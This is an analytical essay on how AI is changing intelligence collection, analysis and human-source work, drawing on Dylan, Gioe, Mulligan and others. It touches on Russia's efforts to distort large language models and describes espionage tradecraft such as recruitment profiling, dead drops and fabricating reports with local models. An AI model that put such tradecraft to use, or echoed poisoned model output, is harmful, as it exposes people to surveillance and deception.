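# Huw Dylan and David Gioe on artificial intelligence and the future of intelligence work

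## The two authors, their writings and how intelligence work is organised

Huw Dylan and David V. Gioe are scholars of intelligence work at King's College London. Intelligence work is the collection and assessment of information, much of it secret, to help a government make decisions. Both write mainly about its history and politics, but they have also written about how digital technology, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), affects it. Dylan came to the subject as a historian of the Cold War, and Gioe worked in intelligence before teaching it.

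Dylan is Reader in Intelligence and International Security in the Department of War Studies and an associated researcher at the Norwegian Intelligence School. He specialises in deception, covert action (operations in which a government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role) and the use of intelligence in diplomacy. His first book, *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War*, came out in 2014. King's College London's page *Dr Huw Dylan* lists articles including one on Operation TIGRESS, a deception connected with Britain's 1952 atomic test, and another on Britain's use of deception to deter its enemies in the early Cold War. This background is relevant to his later writing about AI, because someone who has studied deception for years is likely to ask where a machine's information came from and who might have planted it.

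Gioe served in the FBI, the CIA, the Office of Naval Intelligence and the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to GNSI, a security institute at the University of South Florida where he is a fellow. He specialised in counterintelligence, terrorism and covert operations. Lawfare's *David V. Gioe* says he was a CIA operations officer, so he belonged to the part of the agency that recruits and runs foreigners as secret sources. He took a doctorate at Cambridge, taught history at the US Military Academy at West Point, held a British Academy professorship at King's from 2021 to 2025 and is now a visiting professor there. One of his historical studies is about the handling of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and its British counterpart in the early 1960s. Few academics have such experience, and it makes Gioe a good witness on what running a source involves. It also gives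 him a reason to rate the craft highly, so his judgments about how much of it will survive deserve some extra scrutiny.

Dylan and Gioe have written together, though apparently not about AI. They wrote *The CIA and the Pursuit of Security* (2020) with Michael S. Goodman, a colleague at King's. With Elena Grossfeld, a researcher at King's who studies intelligence organisations and their strategic culture, they wrote "The Autocrat's Intelligence Paradox", on how Vladimir Putin mismanaged Russian intelligence assessments before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Neither man's page at the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI) lists a joint essay on AI. Their views on it therefore have to come from work each published with other people and from one piece Gioe published alone.

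### What each has written on technology and AI

Six publications bear on the subject. In order of date they are:

- **2017.** Gioe alone wrote *The More Things Change* (2017), a chapter on spying through human sources in the "cyber age". It appeared in *The Palgrave Handbook of Security, Risk and Intelligence*, which Dylan edited with Goodman and Robert Dover.
- **2020.** Gioe, Goodman and Tim Stevens published "Intelligence in the Cyber Era: Evolution or Revolution?" in *Political Science Quarterly*. The title states the question they set themselves.
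- **2023.** Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld (2023), in *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, argued that analysts should use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) as a "co-pilot". The article appeared in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Joe Devanny, the first author, also teaches at King's.
- **September 2025.** Dylan and Grossfeld published "Revisionist Future" in *Dialogues on Digital Society*. It concerns what they call Russia's assault on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the distortion of collective memory that follows.
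- **October 2025.** Dylan and Stivang (2025) surveyed emerging technologies in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*. They picked out AI and quantum technologies as the most significant and expected gradual development over the medium term.
- **October 2025.** Gioe and Tony Manganello published "Smart New World" in the same journal ten days later, on adapting clandestine human intelligence to digital advances.

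Dylan, Devanny and Grossfeld made the co-pilot argument without Gioe. Gioe makes the arguments about recruiting and running sources in a digital world, joined in the latest article by Manganello. Dylan's three pieces are explicitly about AI, while Gioe's cover digital technology more broadly, with AI as one part of it. Where Dylan and Gioe seem to agree, they reached their views separately, working with different co-authors on different problems.

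Devanny and colleagues put their questions about analysis to Google Bard, a chatbot, in August 2023. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the article's account of their errors should be checked against newer ones. Its advice on how an agency should organise checking and training depends less on the model used. Since autumn 2025, Dylan and Gioe have written mostly about Russia and the Trump administration. Dylan's latest listed article, written with Grossfeld and published in September 2026, is about President Trump and the undermining of American intelligence power.

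### The intelligence cycle

The standard model of intelligence work is the intelligence cycle, a sequence of five stages: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. American agencies have relied on some version of it for more than eighty years, according to *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

In a hypothetical example, a large state begins moving armoured units towards its border with a smaller one. The foreign minister of a country allied with the smaller state wants to know whether an invasion is coming.

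**Direction** turns the minister's question into requirements that agencies can meet. A satellite operator can't act on "Will they invade?", so officials break it into narrower questions, such as which units have left their barracks, whether they brought fuel, ammunition and field hospitals, whether the army has cancelled leave, and what the president has told the generals. Officials then have to rank these requirements against everything else the agencies are watching, which is often harder. *The Collection Edge*, a 2020 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example. American agencies were already dividing their effort among great-power rivals, terrorism, cyber threats and disinformation when Covid-19 forced them to switch quickly to global health.

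**Collection** gathers the raw material, and the main kinds take their names from where the material comes from:

- Human intelligence (HUMINT) is information obtained from people, often recruited secretly as agents. In this case the agent might be a staff officer who has seen the operational plan.
- Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals, such as the radio traffic between a brigade and its headquarters.
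- Open-source intelligence (OSINT) draws on information that is publicly or commercially available. Residents film trains loaded with tanks and post the videos, and private companies sell satellite photographs of the railhead.
- Agencies also have imagery from their own satellites and aircraft, which they group with maps and other location data as geospatial intelligence.

Photographs and intercepts are good at showing what an army could do. They are much weaker on what its leader has decided, since only a few people may know it, and this is the usual argument for keeping human agents. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* describes a past in which information was so hard to get that agencies put lives in danger for it. On this account, information is now cheap but expensive to process, and real secrets still exist but are far rarer. In the invented case, anyone with a credit card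 can count the tanks, so using a spy is worth the risk only if the spy can report something the pictures cannot show.

During **processing**, officers and machines make the raw material usable but don't yet answer the minister's question. Linguists translate the intercepted calls. Imagery specialists count vehicles and compare the total with last month's. Someone works out where and when each video was filmed, and discards the one that shows an exercise from three years ago. The officer who handles the agent's report removes details that could identify the agent, and notes how he got the information and how reliable he has been.

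**Analysis** tries to establish which explanation of the evidence is right. Here the analysts have three to choose between: a military exercise, a bluff meant to extract concessions, and a real invasion. Thousands of troops near the border fit all three, so even excellent evidence of the troops does little to separate them. Evidence is more helpful when it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose the analysts first give the exercise a 60 per cent chance, the bluff 25 and the invasion 15. They then learn that the field hospitals have stocked blood, which spoils within weeks. They would expect this in 5 per cent of exercises, 15 per cent of bluffs and 60 per cent of invasions. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching expectation, and rescaling the results to add up to 100, raises the chance of invasion from 15 per cent to 57.

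Few analysts work with figures this neat, but the reasoning is the same when they do it in words. The example also shows why deception makes their job so much harder. If the larger state knows that foreigners watch for movements of blood supplies, it might move them in half of its bluffs. The same report then raises the chance of invasion only to 37 per cent, and a bluff becomes the most likely explanation at 51 per cent. The estimate now depends heavily on how likely this particular leadership is to go that far to make a threat convincing. Analysts can't get that figure from the satellite pictures or the hospital report, so they have to judge it from what they know of the country and the people who run it.

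The product is an assessment, a reasoned judgment about what is happening or likely to happen, with a stated degree of confidence. Here the analysts might judge that an invasion within a month is more likely than not, with moderate confidence because the evidence on the leader's intentions comes from a single source. **Dissemination** means getting the assessment to the minister in time to act on it. If the minister then asks what would make the larger state back down, that is a new requirement and the cycle starts again.

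This last stage can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with technology. A ruler who punishes unwelcome reports will soon get fewer of them, however good the collection was. Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld examined this problem in their paper on Putin, and Dylan and Grossfeld return to it in their recent work on Trump. The problem is a reason to doubt that better tools alone will produce better decisions.

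Real work doesn't follow the cycle so neatly. Analysts go back to the collectors halfway through a draft, and an alarming intercept may reach a minister before anyone has analysed it. Some recent critics want to replace the model altogether. *Emergent Intelligence* describes a volume of data, and a need for immediate response, beyond what the cycle was built to handle. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published by the national security news site The Cipher Brief, criticises the traditional report as a snapshot that starts to go out of date as soon as its author finishes it. It proposes storing analysts' judgments as structured data that they can update continuously. In the invented case, the minister would then have a running estimate in place of Tuesday's report. Someone would still have to ask the question, gather the evidence and judge it, so the five stages remain useful for showing where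 a given tool fits.

### The AI tools that matter here

The oldest of these tools is pattern recognition, in which software learns from examples to pick out a tank in a photograph or one transmitter among thousands. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, traces the CIA's concern with Soviet work on AI back to 1964, when pattern recognition was already one of researchers' aims. Translation and transcription software turns foreign speech into text that an analyst can search, and Ewbank (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, counts both among the CIA's uses of AI. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses such models to summarise open-source material and has a chatbot that analysts can question, according to The Cipher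 Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. AI agents can carry out a task in several steps. One could search the day's reports on the border, compare them with yesterday's, flag what has changed and draft a note. In intelligence work, "agent" normally means a person who has agreed to spy. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a study by the American think tank SCSP, considers the use of AI agents in human intelligence.

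It is hard to establish from outside how widely agencies use these tools. Devanny and colleagues cited a British system called INDEX, which lets analysts search government and external reports and can extract and summarise the main information. Three years later, in November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* still said only that it was "likely" that intelligence agencies use AI to summarise, translate, profile people and gauge sentiment. The CIA has disclosed somewhat more. It recently produced its first "autonomous" intelligence report, according to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, an article in the technology press. But the same sentence of the article describes the report as generated "with AI assistance", so it is unclear how much of the work a human analyst did.

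## Whether AI is an evolution or a revolution in intelligence work

AI would be a revolution in intelligence work if it changed the work's purpose, officers' methods or how agencies organise themselves. It would be an evolution if officers kept doing the same work faster or on a larger scale. Software that translates ten thousand intercepted calls a day, where a team of linguists managed a hundred, looks like an evolution. Software that chooses which calls to intercept next is closer to a revolution, because officers used to make that choice.

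Evolution and revolution are hard to separate in practice, because a big enough change in scale can change the method. When linguists have time for only one call in a hundred, someone has to guess which call is worth translating, and guessing well takes skill. Once software translates every call, the hard part becomes finding the few that matter among thousands of translations.

Whether spy satellites revolutionised intelligence work depends on what counts as a revolution. In August 1960 the American satellite programme Corona photographed more Soviet territory in its first successful mission than the U-2 spy plane had in all its flights. About a year later analysts cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far below what many in Washington had feared. The government also set up a new agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, to run the satellites.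 Methods and organisation had changed, but the purpose was still to tell the president what the Soviet Union had. Satellites were therefore a revolution if a change in methods or organisation is enough, but not if the purpose has to change. Some of the disagreement about AI comes from the same ambiguity.

In 2020, Gioe, Goodman and Stevens asked whether the cyber era was an evolution or a revolution in intelligence. That answer also depends on whether the test is how spies work or what they are looking for. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had copied the background-check records of more than 21 million people, more than any agent with a camera could have photographed. The method was new, but a spy in the personnel office would have wanted the same files.

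### The case for gradual change

Dylan's answer for AI comes from the survey he wrote with Nicholas Stivang, without Gioe. Dylan and Stivang start from the view that technology and intelligence work shape each other.

Dylan and Gioe expect new data-generating technologies to spread through society and act as a catalyst for AI and quantum technologies, the two they rank highest. Cars that log journeys and watches that log pulses produce more records than any agency could hire people to read. AI makes these records usable, and the records in turn make AI more valuable to an agency.

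Dylan and Stivang accept that elements of these technologies have already disrupted core features of intelligence work. Their forecast of gradual development covers only the pace of change over the medium term, so the eventual change could still be very large, and someone looking back from 2050 might well call it a revolution. The forecast is also hard to refute, since one dramatic year can always count as a step in a longer development. A fair test would be whether agencies soon hand whole stages of the work to machines or reorganise around them; faster translation would not settle the question.

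*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier article in the CIA's journal, was more sceptical. It called talk of revolution premature and the drive to put generative AI into the most sensitive systems irresponsible. It also described the systems as brittle and untested, a judgment from early 2024 that has held up poorly as models have improved. The article warned too that the new era might be defined by "which agencies make themselves overly dependent" on AI, and therefore vulnerable. That warning is still relevant, because better tools make overdependence more likely, as officers rely more on a tool that is usually right.

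### The case for a revolution

Anthony Vinci, a former chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles American satellite imagery and maps, expects a "revolution in intelligence affairs". According to Small Wars Journal's *AI, Autonomous Systems and Espionage* (2025), this revolution would make machines more than tools for collection and analysis. In the invented border crisis, one program could detect that bridging equipment has left its depot and order another satellite pass. A second program could then read the new picture and raise the estimated chance of invasion, all without a request from an officer. The first program would be a customer for intelligence as well as a producer. The larger state would also have a reason to work out what would fool the programs.

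Vinci supports the claim by arguing that intelligence has spread beyond military and political matters to economics, agriculture, science and genetic information, and that agencies are bringing AI into every stage of the cycle (summarised by Small Wars Journal, 2026). He also expects the United States and its adversaries eventually to use AI spies. The broader range of subjects is weak evidence for a revolution caused by AI, since the CIA was already estimating Soviet grain harvests during the Cold War. Agencies could also use AI at every stage without changing the stages much. The prediction of AI spies is a stronger argument, because they would change who does the work, but Vinci expects them only "eventually", so he and Dylan may not disagree about the next few years.

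Rachel Grunspan, a retired CIA officer, and two of the agency's strategists, Jessica D. Smith and Elizabeth VanderVeen, set out a more detailed plan in *Emergent Intelligence*. Because they consider the cycle too slow for today's data, they want collection, analysis and dissemination to happen at the same time. Teams of officers and AI systems would share a common pool of data and pass findings directly to one another. The change would come in three phases:

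- **Foundation.** AI automates repetitive tasks and processes data. Officers spend less time gathering and sorting material by hand and more time supervising the systems and verifying what they produce.
- **Collaboration.** AI combines many kinds of source and adapts as conditions change, while officers guide the hypotheses and plan for different scenarios.
- **Strategic architecting.** AI monitors world events and helps to develop strategies, including influence operations. Officers concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

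The first phase is evolution by almost any definition. The third would change the purpose of the work, because teams would try to shape what an adversary does as well as report on it. The CIA has long done both, but has treated covert action as a separate activity with its own controls. American law requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and to inform Congress. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen want teams to act within their mission without referring decisions upwards, and they describe AI that autonomously finds and exploits opportunities for influence. They also say humans keep the final decision. It is hard to see how all of this fits together, or how a team could judge impartially whether its own operation had worked.

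They offer the plan as a proposal for research and development. They acknowledge that it depends on substantial advances in AI and related technologies, and they give no dates or trial results. Their diagnosis of the cycle's problems is more convincing than their replacement for it. An agency could run the stages in parallel and share data more widely without adopting the third phase.

The people agencies watch may also judge the size of the change differently from intelligence officers. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* compares the possible effect of new AI tools on surveillance with that of the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s, when much of people's correspondence first crossed networks in readable form. An officer might see AI as the old work on a larger scale, but someone whose messages no one previously had time to read might see a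 fundamental change, because those messages could now be read.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Events in late 2026 further challenged the view that AI is changing intelligence work gradually. Spies care about quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of particles, mainly because a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. AI threatened part of that encryption first, through mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

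The companies didn't name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. These are the two main families of public-key encryption. RSA relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying the primes 61 and 53 gives 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes some searching. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no ordinary computer using published methods could find the primes in a useful time. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut in this search, and a large enough one would let someone who knew it work out the key and read the messages.

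The companies have not published how large theirs is, and they and British officials say there is no immediate threat. But the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warned that adversaries already collect encrypted material to decrypt once they can. New encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it. If a foreign service recorded an embassy's traffic in 2019 and learns to read it in 2029, it may find the names of people who are still in danger.

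For the codebreaker, this looks like an evolution. Agencies intercepted and decrypted messages long before computers, and a new shortcut lets them read more. The bigger change is who made the discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised the method later known as RSA, and Britain kept it secret until 1997. In 2026 two companies found the weaknesses and told the government. The NSA may already have known about them, but outsiders can't tell. Even so, important codebreaking now happens in firms that agencies do not control. This organisational change is the best evidence against the view that AI is changing intelligence work only gradually.

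The companies have also begun to handle some findings more as an intelligence agency would. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an earlier attack, found with its model Mythos Preview, on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK. The company shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and later published it in a paper. But for the December findings, which concern cryptography already in use, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

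The response to the findings, however, supports Dylan and Stivang. In August 2024 the American standards body NIST published its first standards for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that more than two years later, with a deadline of 1 January approaching, the NSA was still urging the operators of national security systems to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years from now and have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. Even companies that found the problem, and have good reason to hurry, need months to replace the affected cryptography.

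### Fast models and slow agencies

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave her own warning on the day of the joint statement. She told a conference in Doha to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption" and described defenders racing to patch flaws that AI had found, according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026). MI6 was also tracking the risk that AI would speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons.

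Most of this is about what others may do with AI. It gives MI6 a new subject to watch, as nuclear physics did in the 1940s, but is weak evidence that the service itself now works differently. Metreweli did call MI6 an early adopter of AI and said "we're with the labs", according to Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Her earlier *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (2025) described most of the service's work as happening far from headquarters, where officers recruit and run agents. In the same speech, which UK Defence Journal previewed, she said she wanted mastery of technology to "infuse everything we do".

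Agencies can change slowly while AI improves quickly, partly because AI may speed up only some of their work. Suppose an assessment takes 40 hours, with 24 spent on processing and drafting and 16 on checking, review and approval. A tool that makes processing and drafting ten times faster cuts them to 2.4 hours and the total to 18.4, so the agency works about twice as fast. Even an instantaneous tool could not bring the total below 16 hours, and if analysts use the time they save to write more drafts, the reviewers fall behind.

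The Cipher Brief describes similar unevenness in American agencies. Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has repeatedly said that AI is revolutionising work with imagery, including video that people once had to review by hand. Validation and policymakers' use of intelligence have not modernised as quickly. The article concludes that tradecraft, more than technology, now limits performance. In Britain, at least, the law seems unlikely to be the main constraint, since Privacy International found that intelligence agencies can be exempt from several safeguards that bind other users of AI.

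The gradual view depends on these delays lasting, and they may not if AI becomes good enough to do much of the checking and to rebuild the software around it. Metreweli spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. If she is right, agencies may have much less time to adjust than they had with past technologies. Attackers can also adopt a tool without waiting for a procurement board. In the same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was "AI-enabled". Some services were still offline a week after the attack. For now the evidence favours Dylan and Stivang on how agencies change, but it gives much less support to a gradual forecast for the threats they face.

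### How agencies should organise

Dylan, Devanny and Grossfeld advise using generative AI as a co-pilot, which suits this mixture of fast technology and slow institutions. An agency can start with the work its analysts already do, without first replacing the intelligence cycle. But it needs to recruit and train people who can tell when the AI is wrong. If checking is the bottleneck, hiring only engineers will make it worse, because the agency will produce more drafts without gaining anyone who knows the country well enough to check them.

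Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen's training proposals are more practical than their talk of strategic architecting suggests. They want officers to learn how AI systems reach their outputs and how to explain the results to policymakers, and they include judgment and ethics as well as technical skills. They would later add data science and scenario planning. Much of this training would be useful even if the third phase never arrived.

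Procurement has to allow for models that become outdated within months. Otto, reporting on the NSA advisory, concludes that readiness depends on agility, the ability to replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. The same holds for AI models. A five-year contract for a single model could leave analysts with an obsolete system for most of the contract. An agency could instead buy the model separately from the software around it and keep a set of past cases for testing each replacement.

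Agencies will now find it hard to avoid working closely with companies. The American government learned of the cryptography findings through its contacts with Anthropic and OpenAI, which say they consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Agencies therefore need technical staff with security clearances who can understand such a finding on the day it arrives, and some means of checking what a company tells them. Metreweli urged developers to open their labs and technologies to testing, but companies can refuse. Access is harder for Britain, whose agencies would have to seek it from firms based in another country.

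Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen fear that agencies slow to adopt AI will fall behind more adaptable adversaries, while the sceptic of 2024 feared that hasty ones would become dependent. An agency can take both fears seriously by adopting AI faster for some tasks than for others. It could let AI translate an archive of old intercepts now, since a linguist can check a sample and a mistake would do little harm. It should wait much longer before letting a system run an influence operation, because the target government may respond before anyone notices an error.

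## Collecting secrets and public information with AI

Gioe has written about collecting intelligence from secret human sources, and Dylan has written with the propaganda scholar Thomas Colley about collecting it from public information. AI helps with both kinds of collection, but it also helps security services catch agents and helps propagandists plant false material.

KCSI lists Gioe and Manganello's "Smart New World" with the subtitle "adapting human intelligence for the digital age", so they evidently expect human intelligence work to continue in some form. Lobo Institute's *The Relevance of HUMINT in the Digital Era* cites Gioe's 2017 chapter on biometrics, such as fingerprints and iris scans, and on the information about intelligence officers that has reached the internet. Both make it harder for an officer to work undetected in a country that watches foreigners closely. If an officer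 crossed a border in 2015 under one name and returns with a new passport, his fingerprints will still match the old record.

### Recruiting an agent

In the invented border crisis, satellite pictures show the tanks but not what the president has decided. A case officer, who recruits and runs agents, therefore looks for someone who knows. Mulligan, who worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America, sets out what AI could change at each step. He writes about what officers ought to do and makes few claims about current practice.

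Finding the right person to recruit is mostly a search problem, which AI is good at. Officers can use it to build a character profile from a candidate's "digital dust", the traces people leave on social media and elsewhere, as the Indian think tank ORF describes. Here the search might turn up a logistics colonel with large debts. The colonel's own security service can run the same search on its staff and start watching him first. The Strategist's *Do cyber spies dream of electric shadows?* suggests that services could also use AI to create fake employee or informant records, so that anyone who steals the database can't trust it.

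Mulligan thinks a more basic obstacle is that an officer may meet a useful source without realising it. For example, someone who complains at dinner about extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, may be describing how a country evades export controls. He wants every case officer to learn the basic concepts of AI and to receive regularly updated requirements. Headquarters can supply deeper expertise.

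The officer then has to assess why the colonel might agree. The traditional motives are money, ideology, compromise and ego. Mulligan expects people who work on AI to be unusual, because some are troubled by what they are building. They may be more receptive to a pitch about developing AI with care than to one about beating China. Software can compare a candidate's posts with earlier reports and suggest which motive is strongest. But a colonel who knows that foreigners read his posts can write them to mislead, and his security service can help him.

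Mulligan imagines a language model trained for persuasion that would help an officer approach a potential agent. It would suggest what to say, which objections to expect and even what to wear, and it could prompt the officer through an earpiece. He also proposes that an AI system handle the first contact with "walk-ins", people who turn up and offer to spy. Most are fabricators, disturbed or sent by the other side, but some of the best agents began this way. Oleg Penkovsky, whose case Gioe has studied, tried several times to reach Western officials before anyone took him on. A filter that rejected odd and persistent callers might have rejected him too, so it would be safer to use the system to prepare officers for meetings than to turn people away.

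SCSP would keep certain decisions for an accountable human, including the final decision to recruit, the tasks an agent receives and anything that puts the agent at significant risk. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, doubts that officers can move recruitment online in Russia and China, where they most need a safer method. He calls this difficulty a "tradecraft paradox". Agents come to trust an officer by meeting him, but meetings are the riskiest part of the work.

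### Meetings, digital traces and cover

AI favours the security service most clearly when an intelligence officer meets an agent. Following a well-trained officer used to take several teams, with cars and long hours of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras and software reduce the labour needed. Mulligan describes systems that would treat anyone who passes an officer in the street as a possible partner in a "brush pass", a quick handover between apparent strangers, and identify that person by face. Small drones could cover every exit of a building. Much was already possible in 2010, when the Emirati services quickly identified the members of a Mossad team that had assassinated a senior Hamas figure in Dubai. CSIS uses the case to show how "smart city" technology and biometric data have changed human operations.

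Stored data may be a bigger threat than live surveillance. David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist and spy novelist whom Mulligan quotes, gives the example of a dead drop, a hiding place where one person leaves material for another. The agent might not collect the material for a week, but cameras would record both visits, and analysts could look for the pattern long afterwards.

Suppose that any resident of a city of ten million has a one in a hundred chance of passing a particular drop site in a given week for innocent reasons. If the officer uses three sites in different districts, about ten residents will have passed all three in the right weeks by chance. With a fourth site, the expected number falls to 0.1, so the agent is probably the only person who passed all four. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because people who commute along the same roads pass the same sites.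 A careful officer would choose sites on such roads and use each agent sparingly.

The calculation works only if the service already knows which officer to follow. Mulligan similarly doubts that any system could pick out the one paper cup that hides a memory card among all the cups people drop in a city every day. But a service can inspect every cup that a suspected officer drops. He concludes that cover, the false identity or job that explains an officer's presence, will matter more, and he expects a bigger role for officers with no visible link to an embassy. When Harold Nicholson, who taught tradecraft at the CIA, sold trainees' names to Moscow in the 1990s, the agency could manage the damage. Mulligan thinks a similar betrayal now could be catastrophic.

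This is the weakest part of his case, because cover is also what digital traces damage most. CSIS warns that rival services can use video and digital dust to identify an officer under cover. Gioe's point about biometrics raises the same worry. An officer posing as a business consultant now needs years of invented photographs, colleagues and purchases. Generative AI could help produce these, but it can't add false entries to a foreign government's old border records.

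Officers can also use AI to plan. Software that helps a retailer choose a shop's location could help an officer choose a meeting place, or a route that would expose anyone following. But the security service could run similar software and predict the choice. Mulligan would therefore keep some independent and idiosyncratic human judgment in the plan.

Intelligence services keep checking an agent for as long as he reports. Fabrication is an old problem, but few people could keep up a convincing false career as a spy. Mulligan points out that a fabricator can now run a language model on his own computer, give it his earlier reports and his colleagues' names, and ask for plausible secrets. The fabricator can also forge photographs and documents, which once usually required an intelligence service's help. A good forgery is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that an intelligence service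 is behind the agent.

AI also offers ways to catch an agent who fabricates intelligence. Researchers have built a model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field. If five of a service's hundred agents are fabricating, a model with 98 per cent accuracy will flag nearly all five, along with about two honest agents. At 80 per cent, it will flag four fabricators and 19 honest agents. An agency that dropped everyone flagged by the less accurate model would lose far more good sources than bad ones. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason to check whether the agent really works where he claims to, which drones could help with.

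### Whether human sources will matter more

Despite these dangers, Mulligan expects human intelligence to grow in importance. AI will make good technical collection cheap, so rivals will have it too, and agencies will need another source of advantage. He compares this with betting on horses, where gamblers with statistical models beat those who relied on instinct in the 1980s. Once every serious gambler had a model, the odds reflected what the models could predict, and instinct gave an edge again.

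The premise is sound. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* describes how open sources let weaker states build capable intelligence services without costly secret access, with Ukraine as an example. The analogy is less convincing. A betting tip loses its value once everyone has it, but a photograph of tanks at the border is still useful to a foreign minister when ten other governments have it too. Mulligan is more convincing about secrets that technical collection can't easily reach, such as leaders' intentions or files on a computer with no network connection.

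He also argues that human sources can help to sort real signals from fakes. Suppose an adversary generates ten deepfake phone calls for every real one, so that an intercepted call has a one in eleven chance of being real. An agent who knows that the defence minister rang the president on Tuesday can tell the analysts which recording to trust, even if he doesn't know what they discussed. But each agent knows about only a few calls, and he may be inventing things himself. Mulligan accepts this, but replies that disinformation will not overwhelm human reporting the way it could overwhelm interception. He is probably right about volume, but a single trusted liar can still do great harm, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did before the 2003 war with invented stories about mobile weapons laboratories.

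His last argument is that if AI weakens encryption, or makes every voice on a telephone suspect, officers will need ways to communicate that don't depend on electronics. The cryptography findings of December 2026 make this argument stronger than when he published it in March. Dead drops and brush passes could meet this need, but street cameras make them harder to conceal.

Mulligan counts Ignatius among those who believe that technology threatens human intelligence as a whole, but the two disagree less than this suggests. Ignatius's point about permanent data concerns the difficulty and danger of running an agent, while Mulligan is writing about an agent's value. Agents can become more valuable even as they become harder and more dangerous to run. Mulligan himself says that his argument is compatible with a falling supply of human intelligence. Services might end up running far fewer agents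 in heavily watched capitals and valuing each of them more.

The public evidence doesn't settle how far this will go. Hardiman writes in *The End of the Spy?* that signals intelligence contributes to 60 per cent of the American president's daily briefings and has overtaken human intelligence. But that measures how often each source appears, and one report on a leader's intentions may be worth more than a hundred intercepts. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had warned its stations about the loss of dozens of informants. The causes included poor tradecraft and too much trust in sources, so technology doesn't explain all the losses. Successes are no better a guide, because governments choose which ones to publicise. Defense One (2026), reporting on Mulligan's article, noted that the Trump administration had recently made a point of publicising what CIA operatives had contributed.

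Better evidence would come from how services catch spies. If stored footage and travel records regularly expose officers whom nobody had suspected, Ignatius's worry is justified and better cover will not be enough. If most cases still begin with a defector, a traitor or a careless mistake, the careful officer Mulligan describes can still operate. Spy trials sometimes reveal how a spy was caught, though prosecutors have reasons to hide their methods. Agencies could also count how often a human report changed an assessment that technical sources had left open.

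### The attack on public information

Anyone who doubts that agents are worth the risk will want to rely more on open sources, but people try to undermine these too. Colley and Dylan published "The War on Open-Source Intelligence" in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2025. KCSI (2025) also lists an article by them on the strategic logic of trolling in diplomacy. These articles and Dylan's work with Grossfeld on Russia and language models make the deliberate spoiling of public information a main theme of Dylan's recent writing.

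Nieman Reports' *Open-Source Journalism in a Wired World* describes one such attack. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, volunteers led by Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used social media footage to corroborate claims about a launcher that pro-Russian militiamen had operated. The Russian defence ministry responded with the same kind of evidence, satellite images that had apparently been doctored.

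Flooding the internet with falsehoods may deceive investigators better than a single forgery. *Evidence poisoning*, a July 2026 commentary from The Trench, warns that investigators gain confidence when several apparently unrelated sources agree, and that it is getting harder to establish whether sources are independent. If five independent websites each get a claim wrong one time in five, all five will be wrong together less than once in 3,000 times, but the chance rises to one in five if one person secretly runs them all. AI makes this deception easy because it can write the same lie in five styles.

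Some of the damage comes from people acting without government backing. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports a spike in verified "OSINT" accounts on X since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, many of which add noise through poor analysis. Governments can also cut off the supply of information. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme.

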